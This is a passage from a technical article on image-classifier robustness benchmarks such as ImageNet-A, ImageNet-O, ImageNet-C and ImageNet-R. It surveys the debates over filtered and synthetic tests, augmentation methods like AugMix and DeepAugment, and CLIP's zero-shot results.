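The largest gains came from new designs. Res2Net replaces the blocks of a ResNet with ones that process features at several scales. DeiT is a vision transformer, a network that has no convolutional layers and instead learns which parts of a picture to relate to each other. DeiT-small beat Res2Net-50, which has a similar number of parameters, but part of its lead may come from its training, which includes blending pairs of pictures. This method, called Mixup, had added about 4 points to ResNet-50's score.

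Hendrycks and colleagues also added 80% of ImageNet-A to the ResNet-50's training and tested it on the rest, where its accuracy stayed below 2%. By contrast, networks trained on a known type of noise had beaten people on that noise. ImageNet-A has no single distortion to learn, and the limit on repeated mistakes makes its errors more varied. But 80% of the set is only about 30 pictures per category, so training on many more pictures of the same kind might still help.

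### Color, texture and background

After looking at tens of thousands of candidate pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues described several patterns in the mistakes. Networks applied some labels too broadly, for example by labeling bicycles and circles as tricycles, or thin radiating lines as harvestmen (spider-like animals). They also relied too much on color and texture. A network confidently labeled one picture "banana" but classified it correctly after its colors were changed.

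Networks also learned to associate objects with their usual surroundings, such as hummingbirds with hummingbird feeders, shovels with snow, and nails with wood. Some predictions were erratic. Networks classified different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, tried to measure how much the background mattered. They noticed that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small and to appear in cluttered scenes and odd places, such as a stingray on a shore. They took 100 random pictures and mapped which regions had most influenced a ResNeXt's answers. In about 70% of the pictures the model got wrong, these regions didn't overlap with the object.

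Li and colleagues then had ten volunteers crop the pictures around the objects. Accuracy rose from 5.9% to 34.8% for a ResNeXt-101 and from 0% to 25.2% for the downloadable ResNet-50. Cropping also enlarges the object, so they repeated the ResNet-50 test with the objects kept at about their original size, and accuracy was 16.9%. They attributed the gain from 0% to 16.9% to removing the background and the rest to enlargement.

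The ResNet-50 figures probably overstate both effects. Its score on the original pictures was zero because of the filter, so almost any change to the pictures could only raise it. EfficientNet-B7, a stronger network that wasn't used as a filter, is a better guide. Its accuracy rose from 38.1% to 49.3% when the pictures were cropped, with a lower input resolution to offset the enlargement. Background therefore matters, but EfficientNet-B7 still mislabeled about half of the pictures without it.

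Whether this counts against ImageNet-A depends on the classifier's job. Li and colleagues agreed that an ideal classifier should handle small objects and unusual backgrounds. But in many systems, another component finds the object first and the classifier only has to name it, so ImageNet-A may make such a classifier look worse than it is.

A more basic flaw is that some pictures have two correct answers. One "lynx" picture also shows a chair. The volunteers removed 127 pictures because they contained several categories or because nobody could recognize the object even when told the label. One picture labeled "ambulance" had no ambulance in it. The 127 removed pictures are 1.7% of ImageNet-A, so they would lower a perfect classifier's score by a point or two, which is too little to account for scores of 2% or even 28%.

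Li and colleagues also tested people on a harder set of 3,286 pictures, each cropped to leave a normal amount of background and still too hard for ResNet-50. Two annotators who had scored at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures dropped to 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, still well above the best network's 49.6% on the full set.

### ImageNet-O: confident answers about unfamiliar objects

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted ImageNet-O to test out-of-distribution detection with unfamiliar objects in otherwise ordinary ImageNet pictures. Earlier tests had borrowed textures or scenes from other datasets. They started with the full ImageNet collection, removed the 1,000 standard categories, kept the pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those categories, and selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. One shows a T. rex, which looks a lot like a triceratops, one of the standard categories.

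Like ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O treats only 200 categories as familiar, but it uses a different set of 200. The detector has to separate the 2,000 unfamiliar pictures from 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures, 50 for each familiar category. Unfamiliar pictures are the positive class, so a detector that guesses at random would have an expected AUPR of about 16.7% (2,000 out of 12,000).

ResNet-50 had an AUPR of 16.2% on ImageNet-O with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score, slightly worse than chance. An AUPR below chance is possible because the filter chose images that received high-confidence predictions. Better networks helped less than they did on ImageNet-A. Res2Net-152 reached 23.9% and DeiT-base 24.8%.

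Other detectors hardly helped. MaxLogit lowered DenseNet-121's AUPR from 16.1% to 15.8% and raised a large ResNeXt's from 20.5% to 20.6%. Across more than ten networks, it did slightly worse than the MSP. Adding a branch that learns to estimate the network's confidence gave an AUPR of 14.3%, and training a ResNet-50 to recognize rotated pictures as an extra task left its score at 16.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test Outlier Exposure because its developers, including Hendrycks, hadn't been able to make it work on full-size ImageNet pictures.

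All of these scores except the learned confidence come from the network's final outputs. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that feature-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, did well on ImageNet-O, while every score based on logits or probabilities did worse. They explained that the last layer reduces the features to weighted sums and discards anything that doesn't affect those sums, including signs that a picture is unusual.

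Another possible explanation is the filter, which selected pictures with a high softmax probability and so put scores based on the same outputs at a disadvantage. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on texture photographs that no classifier had filtered. Feature scores did worse on photographs of plants from iNaturalist, where the differences to detect are finer.

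ImageNet-O also has a serious labeling problem. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 of its pictures for *In or Out?* (2023) and found that 20.2% of those they could judge contained something from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A picture from the "pickle" category, for instance, may count as a cucumber. The original test treats only 200 of those categories as familiar, so fewer of its pictures are mislabeled, but "cucumber" is one of the 200. As in the test sets that Zhang and colleagues cleaned, a detector loses points for correctly accepting such pictures.

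This flaw now limits what the test can measure. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tried 21 detectors on a large network called EVA02-L, with all 1,000 categories as familiar. When the threshold accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the best detector also accepted 18.0% of ImageNet-O. But if a fifth of those pictures are familiar, even a perfect detector would accept about 19%. ImageNet-O would then be unable to distinguish this detector from a perfect one, even though the same detector and network wrongly accepted 16.9% of NINCO, the set that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand.

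EVA02-L's training data also included ImageNet-21K, which contains the kinds of objects in ImageNet-O. Hendrycks and colleagues had advised against training on it because that would make the test trivial. In their experiment, however, pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K raised its AUPR only to 21.9%, so the extra data alone may not explain EVA02-L's result.

### A test aimed at one network

A test filtered with one network is biased against that network, and may also be biased against similar ones. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 100 of the same 1,000 photographs, including 50 that both mislabel. They are equally accurate, but on a test made from the first classifier's mistakes, the first scores 0% and the second 50%. A test made from the second classifier's mistakes would reverse the scores.

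In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) objected that filtered tests of language models give researchers an incentive to build models that are different without being better, because a new model can top the rankings by making either fewer mistakes or just different ones. They also pointed out that any imperfect model would fail a test made entirely of its own errors, so a benchmark isn't useful just because current models fail it.

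ImageNet-A shows signs of this bias. AlexNet makes far more mistakes than ResNet-18 on ordinary pictures, but it scored higher on ImageNet-A, 1.8% to 1.2%. The bias also complicates the conclusion that better designs help more than better training. Hendrycks and colleagues tested every training method on a ResNet-50, the design the filter had targeted, then compared the results with those of different designs.

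Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50, the network used to choose ImageNet-A's images, scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet went with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. On unfiltered test sets, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later models closed the gap more slowly.

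Taori and colleagues took this as evidence that filtering a test doesn't necessarily make it harder for long. They compared ImageNet-A to SWAG, a filtered test of common sense about everyday situations. When SWAG came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. ImageNet-A stayed hard for longer, though later models trained on much more data did far better on it.

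The most direct test of the objection was done on language models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models in turn to filter four datasets, then ranked all 18 on the filtered datasets. Their filter trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal features and removes the examples that most of them get right.

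Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for all the models. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. A model almost always fell several places in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Some of these changes were noise, since small differences in accuracy can change the order when every model scores between 35% and 45%.

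The remaining examples were also the ones human annotators had disagreed about most, so filtering keeps questions with disputed labels as well as hard ones. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) tested a similar filter on both language and images and found that people also did worse on the filtered questions. But their scores fell much less than any model's, so disputed labels can't explain all of the difficulty.

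Part of this criticism applies less to ImageNet-A. Graduate students checked each picture, and Li and colleagues later removed only 1.7% of them. Difference from ResNet-50, the filter network, also doesn't fully explain how models rank. ResNet-152 has a similar design to ResNet-50 but scored almost three times as high as DenseNet-121, which has a different design. A vision transformer with no convolutional layers still gets more than 70% of the pictures wrong, which would be hard to explain if they captured only ResNet-50's peculiarities.

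These replies support using ImageNet-A to show that networks share weaknesses, but not treating a difference of a few points between two networks as meaningful. Some of that difference may reflect how closely each network resembles ResNet-50, the architecture of both models used to filter the images. Phang and colleagues recommended testing many models and never judging a test's difficulty by the model that filtered it. They thought that filtering with several different models might reduce the bias. Whether it does became a question again when the Center for AI Safety used language models to screen exam questions.

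### Hard cases and typical ones

Only about one in a thousand of the downloaded dragonfly pictures ended up in ImageNet-A, so a score of 2% gives almost no information about how often a classifier will fail on a new dragonfly picture. The 8,925 pictures left after the first filter don't give an error rate either, because that filter removed near misses and may have kept pictures that users had mislabeled.

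Bowman and Dahl raised a related problem. Filtering removes whatever the filter model already does well. If a new network were worse than ResNet-50 at clear close-ups of dragonflies, ImageNet-A might not reveal it. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) also warned that a filter meant to remove shortcuts may remove examples that are simply easy. Researchers can get around this by also reporting accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which shows whether a model that improved on hard cases got worse on easy ones.

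Bowman and Dahl accepted that many standard language tests had become too easy. They preferred to fix this with larger and better-labeled tests, and suggested occasional contests that measure how hard it is to find valid failures of each competing system. Because the search is done separately for each system, none benefits merely from being unlike the model used as the filter.

Rare failures can still matter. A classifier that handles a million pictures a day and gets one in a thousand badly wrong makes 1,000 such mistakes daily, but a random test set of 10,000 pictures would contain only about ten examples to study. Filtering for pictures the classifier gets wrong gives researchers thousands of examples, but they still need a random sample of the pictures the system will receive to measure how often the mistakes happen.

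## 2019 to 2021: ImageNet-R and the dispute over synthetic tests

Stylized training had shown that a model could improve on ImageNet-C without improving on ImageNet-A, but researchers still competed to lower ImageNet-C's summary score, the mean Corruption Error (mCE). They relied mainly on data augmentation, or training on altered copies of images. By 2020, they had cut a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 53.6%, but they disagreed about how much of this progress would carry over to real photographs.

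### AugMix

A network that trains on one fixed distortion tends to memorize it. Applying many edits in a row adds variety but soon degrades the picture. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) proposed making several short chains of simple edits and blending the results. The edits include rotating a picture, shifting it sideways and reducing its number of color levels.

For each training picture x, AugMix makes three altered versions, applying one to three randomly chosen edits to each. It averages them with random weights and blends the average with the original:

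$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

The weights w add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. If m is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up 40% of the new picture and the altered versions make up 30%, 18% and 12%.

The network trains on the original and two of these blends, x′ and x″, with a penalty for treating them differently:

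$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda\,\text{JS}\left(p(x);\,p(x');\,p(x'')\right)$$

The first term is the usual training penalty. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three sets of probabilities are, on average, from their mean. Suppose a classifier for dogs and cats gives "dog" a probability of 90% for the original and one blend but 60% for the other blend. The mean probability of "dog" is 80%, and the divergence is about 0.06. If all three sets of probabilities were the same, the divergence would be zero.

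On CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C, a standard network had an error rate of 26.9%. Training on one random chain of edits per picture reduced this to 17.0%, mixing several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency penalty reduced it to 11.2%. The single random chain accounted for almost two thirds of the total reduction.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%. It also lowered the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%, whereas stylized training had raised it. The 80.6% baseline is about four points higher than the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error. Training the same architecture differently can evidently change its mCE by several points, so the fairest comparison is with a baseline from the same experiment.

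To follow the spirit of ImageNet-C's rules, Hendrycks and colleagues left out edits that overlapped with the test corruptions, including changes to contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur.

### Training on noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a similar result with a much older idea. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 on batches in which half the pictures had random Gaussian noise added. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, slightly above the 48.3% they measured for AugMix.

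Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, so this comparison favors noise training. On the 12 corruptions that aren't noise, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1% with noise training, compared with 50.4% for AugMix. Still, the gain of almost five points on blur, weather and digital corruptions was surprising after the failures that Geirhos and colleagues had reported in 2018. Rusak and colleagues pointed out that the earlier study had used far stronger noise, and found that strength mattered a great deal. Training with speckle noise, which the rules allow, gave 46.4% accuracy on the full test.

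They then replaced the fixed noise with noise from a second network, which learns to produce the noise that causes the most classification errors while the classifier learns to resist it. Unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, this network does not tailor its noise to each picture. Combined with stylized training, the method reached 52.6% on all of ImageNet-C and 50.6% without the noise corruptions, practically the same as AugMix.

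Ordinary adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%. The losses were especially large on fog and contrast.

### Why noise training can hurt in fog

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for such trade-offs in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail, such as fur. Natural photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies. Random noise changes every pixel independently, so it is spread evenly over all frequencies and does relatively more damage to fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mainly affect the low frequencies.

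If a network trains on noisy pictures, fine detail becomes unreliable and the network learns to depend more on broad patterns. This should help with noise and with other damage to detail, and hurt when a corruption changes the broad patterns. Yin and colleagues found this trade-off on CIFAR-10-C:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 78% |
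| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 71% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 83% | 86% |

Yin and colleagues computed the mCE relative to the ordinary network instead of AlexNet. Noise training raised the average accuracy by about six points but lowered the mCE only from 100% to 98%. The noise-trained network made 2.8 times as many mistakes as the ordinary one in fog and 2.4 times as many at low contrast, which almost canceled its gains on other corruptions.

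They also added a single wave pattern of fixed strength to each test picture. As the explanation predicts, the noise-trained network handled high-frequency waves far better than the ordinary network and the lowest-frequency waves somewhat worse. In another experiment, networks reached more than 50% accuracy on ImageNet pictures filtered to leave only fine detail that people could hardly see. Fine detail is therefore informative, and an ordinary network gains nothing by ignoring it until something destroys it.

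The account works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and trained a network on it, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Matching the frequencies of a corruption therefore isn't enough to prepare a network for it. They suggested that natural pictures hold so much of their information in the low frequencies that a network can't easily learn to do without them.

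Yin and colleagues concluded that researchers should train on a wider variety of changes. AutoAugment, in the last column of the table, is a mixture of edits that a search procedure selected to improve accuracy on ordinary pictures. It helped with nearly every corruption, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits. AugMix later drew its edits from AutoAugment's list.

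### Do the edits resemble the test?

Removing the exact test corruptions from training may not be enough. AugMix contains no blur, for instance, but it can average a picture with shifted copies of itself, and the result looks much like motion blur. Rusak and colleagues had noticed that reducing the number of color levels resembles JPEG compression. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) tested whether such resemblances explain the gains.

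They described each edit or corruption t by f(t), the average change it causes in the features of a trained network. The distance between a set of training edits A and a corruption c is then

$$d(A, c) = \min_{a \in A} \left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(c)] \right\|$$

This is the distance from the corruption's typical effect to the closest edit in a large sample. They used the closest edit instead of the average because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

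Mintun and colleagues trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic image edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, error tended to be lower when the distance between the training edits and the corruption was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Edits that moved or distorted the picture helped with motion blur, but color edits did not.

They then built a new test, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"). From 30 new corruptions, they chose the ten whose effects were least like those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that the two tests would be about equally hard for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. The table shows ResNet-50's error rates with different kinds of training.

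| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Stylized pictures | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Hendrycks also helped develop DeepAugment, a later method. Noise in patches and AugMix each reduce error on ImageNet-C by about nine points. On the new test, AugMix reduces error by 5.3 points and noise in patches by 1.1. Models whose robustness came mainly from their design or from more data showed no consistent drop, so the new test isn't simply harder.

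The results also depend on which new corruptions happen to be in the test. All the methods helped a lot with one corruption, a type of noise. When that noise and a checkerboard pattern were left out of the test, AutoAugment and adding noise in patches did barely better than ordinary training, and AugMix was only three points better.

The experiment suggests that a substantial part of the progress in lowering the mCE was specific to ImageNet-C, even though researchers had followed its rules, but that the more varied methods had also improved robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues recommended tuning methods on one group of corruptions and testing them on a dissimilar group. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had supplied for tuning are too similar to the 15 test corruptions to serve this purpose. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data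 augmentation as a dominant way to improve corruption robustness.

### The challenge from natural photographs

All of these experiments used pictures that a program had altered. Taori and colleagues, who circulated early results in late 2019, asked whether robustness to such synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones, meaning differences between sets of unmodified photographs. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The natural tests included ImageNetV2 (a 2019 re-collection of the ImageNet test set), ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes), video frames, and ImageNet-A.

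They objected that researchers often called a method robust when it had merely produced a more accurate classifier. Suppose model A gets 80% of ordinary pictures and 75% of shifted pictures right, while model B gets 90% and 76%. Model B is more accurate on the shifted pictures, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with only 5 for model A.

The size of the loss is not an ideal measure either, because the usual loss depends on a model's accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to the results of 78 standard models, which gives the accuracy on shifted pictures that one would expect from a model's accuracy on ordinary ones. The effective robustness of a model f is its accuracy beyond that expectation:

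$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\right)$$

If standard models with 80% accuracy on ordinary pictures typically get 70% of the shifted ones right, then model A, which scores 80% and 75%, has an effective robustness of +5 points. If standard models with 90% accuracy on ordinary pictures typically get 81% of the shifted ones right, then model B, which scores 90% and 76%, has an effective robustness of −5 points.

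A method can improve a classifier's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both ordinary and shifted pictures, provided it loses more on the ordinary ones. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted pictures when a method is added to a model. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. They were less sensitive to the differences between frames, but an ordinary network would still have given more correct answers.

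Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was less than one point higher (−0.08 compared with −0.77).

Training on much more data was the main exception, though it helped only slightly and inconsistently on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness there was +2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories and −0.2 points for a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images.

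Taori and colleagues reported that in many cases there was "little to no transfer" of robustness from synthetic to natural shifts. Their correlations varied widely, however. Robustness to corruptions was almost uncorrelated with robustness on ObjectNet (0.06) and ImageNet-A (0.02), but its correlations with robustness on the video tests were between 0.50 and 0.65. The video correlations may be higher because video frames often contain blur and compression damage. There is strong evidence that average robustness to many corruptions does not predict robustness in general, but weaker evidence that it predicts nothing about robustness on natural pictures.

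### Accuracy on the line

A year later, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the argument beyond ImageNet in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

The line appears when both accuracies are plotted on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a shift lowers every model by 0.5 on this scale, a model with 84% accuracy falls to 69%, while one with 97.7% falls only to 93%. The two models lose very different numbers of points, but neither has effective robustness because both lie on the line.

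A straight line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. It also fitted accuracy in simulated fog on CIFAR-10-C, so some synthetic shifts follow the same pattern. Training for longer, using more of the training set or changing a network's size generally moved a model along the line, not above it. For such shifts, the most reliable way to do better on unfamiliar data was to build a better classifier.

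One exception was accuracy under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, which did not follow a clear line. This fits the finding that training can greatly change how a network responds to noise. The other exception matters more in practice. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumors in tissue slides from several hospitals and tested them on slides from a new one. Networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new hospital, so a developer could not have used ordinary accuracy to predict which ones would fail there.

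Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, later showed that the relationship can reverse when the training data are noisy and contain irrelevant features, so that models that do better on ordinary data do worse on shifted data. The linear pattern is common, but researchers have to check for it in each new setting before relying on it.

### Four new datasets

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) replied to the early version of Taori and colleagues' work in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They argued that existing natural tests changed many things at once, such as the time, the place and the camera, so nobody could tell which change a method had failed to handle. They also cited an estimate that correcting a statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was built would shrink its accuracy drop from 11 to 14 points down to 3.6. If that is right, there is little lost accuracy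 for any method to recover on ImageNetV2.

Their best-known new dataset is ImageNet-R, where the R stands for "renditions". It has 30,000 pictures showing objects from 200 ImageNet categories as paintings, cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos, toys, sculptures and other renditions. The original ImageNet instructions had told annotators to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings". Hendrycks and colleagues instead searched mainly on Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid online workers to pick out the correct results, and had graduate students check the labels. People can recognize a line drawing about as quickly as a photograph, so a classifier that has learned an object's shape should recognize renditions too. ImageNet-R addresses the same question as Icons-50, but with far more styles and full-size pictures.

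Real Blurry Images is a direct check on ImageNet-C. It has 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. Hendrycks and colleagues found the photographs by adding "blurry" to Flickr searches.

The other two datasets come with their own training sets, which allowed Hendrycks and colleagues to change one thing at a time. StreetView StoreFronts shows businesses of 20 types, such as bakeries and banks, cut out of Google's street photographs. The training pictures were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Separate test sets change the year, the camera or the country. DeepFashion Remixed shows clothing, and its eight shifted test sets vary the item's size in the picture, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom.

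### DeepAugment

The same paper introduced DeepAugment, which makes altered training pictures by passing the originals through a damaged neural network. The network is one built to return almost the same picture it receives, such as one that compresses and restores images or one that sharpens them. DeepAugment randomly changes some of the network's parameters or intermediate results, for example by setting them to zero or reversing their signs. The output still shows the same object, but with odd colors, textures and smears that would be hard to write a program for.

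Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks to make two distorted copies of the ImageNet training set, then trained a classifier on the copies and the original. Using small, untrained networks with random parameters instead gave a similar error on ImageNet-R (57.6%, compared with 57.8%).

DeepAugment lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 60.4%, and adding AugMix lowered it to 53.6%. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, reached 44.5% with both methods. The same architecture reached 51.7% after training on about a billion labeled Instagram pictures, roughly a thousand times as much data.

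### Renditions and real blur

An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabeled 7.9% of normal ImageNet pictures from ImageNet-R's 200 categories and 63.9% of the renditions.

| Network or training method | Error on ordinary pictures | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| First trained on ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| Stylized pictures | 8.9% | 58.5% |
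| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% |

DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points without improving accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the gain can't come from a generally better classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as clear evidence against the view that such methods cannot help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues accepted the result in the updated version of their paper and calculated an effective robustness of +11.2 points for the combination on ImageNet-R.

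But Hendrycks and colleagues refuted a stronger view than Taori and colleagues held. Taori and colleagues had written that current methods rarely helped on the natural tests then available, and that particular synthetic shifts might still predict particular natural ones. ImageNet-R is a favorable case for data augmentation because paintings and embroideries differ from photographs largely in texture, which these methods disturb. Stylized training even applies the styles of artworks to the training pictures. Mintun and colleagues proposed that such resemblance could explain the whole disagreement. A method would help with a natural shift if its edits looked like that shift, and the two groups had chosen different shifts. Mintun and colleagues did not test this on natural pictures, but the explanation fits both sets of results.

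Hendrycks and colleagues also compared methods by the gap between the two error rates, which can mislead. Adversarial training shrank the gap from 56.0 to 43.5 points, the smallest in the table, but the network made more mistakes on both kinds of picture. The gap shrank only because errors rose much more on ordinary pictures than on renditions. Relative robustness is meant to expose such cases.

The results on real blur support ImageNet-C better. The methods ranked nearly the same on the four simulated blurs as on the 1,000 blurry photographs, with only close competitors changing places. DeepAugment with AugMix was best on both, and adversarial training was worst on both. The gains differed greatly in size, however. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error from 65% to 45% on simulated blur, but only from 58.7% to 51.7% on real blur, about a third as much. With 1,000 photographs, each real-blur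 figure has a margin of error of about three points.

Hendrycks and colleagues called their findings "a resounding validation" of synthetic tests. For blur, ImageNet-C correctly identified the better methods, which is the main thing a benchmark has to do, but the methods helped far less on real photos than on ImageNet-C. The paper has no similar check for real snow, fog or camera noise.

### French storefronts

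Data augmentation did very little to improve accuracy on the storefront pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabeled 27.2% of the test pictures from the same source as its training data. Its error rate hardly changed on pictures from a different year or an older camera, staying between 27.7% and 28.6%, but it rose to 56.7% on pictures from France. On those French pictures, the error rate was 55.4% with AugMix and between 57% and 60% with speckle noise, stylized training or DeepAugment.

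Hendrycks and colleagues attributed the failure to French architecture and shop design. Shop signs in another language may also have contributed. Rotating, blending or smearing pictures of North American storefronts cannot show a network what French ones look like, because these differences are not changes of texture or sharpness. They tested only data augmentation on this dataset, because they could keep each copy of the pictures for just 30 days. The results therefore don't show whether a larger network or more varied training data would have helped.

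The clothing pictures gave a similar result across a wider range of methods. A ResNet-50's average precision, where higher is better, fell from 77.6 under familiar conditions to 55.1 under shifted ones. The best method raised the score on shifted pictures only to 58.3, and most improvements on shifted pictures came with improvements on familiar ones. On this dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues agreed with their opponents that only ordinary accuracy seemed to matter.

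They concluded that robustness is not a single quantity. Two ways of improving a ResNet-50 show this especially clearly when the results for ImageNet-A are included:

| Test | ResNet-50 | With AugMix | First trained on ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 76.7% | 65.3% | 65.8% |
| Real Blurry Images (error) | 58.7% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet-R (error) | 63.9% | 58.9% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet-A (error) | 97.8% | 96.2% | 88.6% |
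| French storefronts (error) | 56.7% | 55.4% | not tested |

AugMix and the extra data look equally good on ImageNet-C. But AugMix helps about five times as much as the extra data on renditions, while the extra data help almost six times as much as AugMix on ImageNet-A, so no single number could rank the two methods for every use.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advised researchers to test new methods on several shifts, and ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues wanted researchers to add natural tests to synthetic ones, and to account for ordinary accuracy when doing so. Despite the sharp tone of the exchange, the two recommendations are compatible. Both groups had found that a method's score on one robustness test was a poor guide to its score on a very different one.

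## 2021 to 2026: models trained on web-scale data

Most of the networks in the dispute over synthetic tests had been trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled photographs. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures and did far better on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R than networks trained on ImageNet alone. Researchers have since tried to work out how much of the improvement came from an ability to handle unfamiliar pictures and how much came from similar pictures in CLIP's training data.

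### Classifying without ImageNet training

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. According to OpenAI's announcement of the model, CLIP is trained to predict which of 32,768 snippets of text accompanied a given picture on the web. It learns to do this by giving a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers.

To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and applies the softmax to the similarities:

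$$p_k = \frac{e^{\cos(u, v_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(u, v_j)/\tau}}$$

Here u is the list of numbers for the picture, v_k is the list for description k, and the cosine measures how similar they are, from −1 to 1. Training sets the small constant τ. If τ is 0.01 and a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to the description of a dog, 0.25 to that of a cat and 0.20 to that of a horse, "dog" gets a probability of about 95%. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled examples of the categories.

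OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures:

| Test | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |

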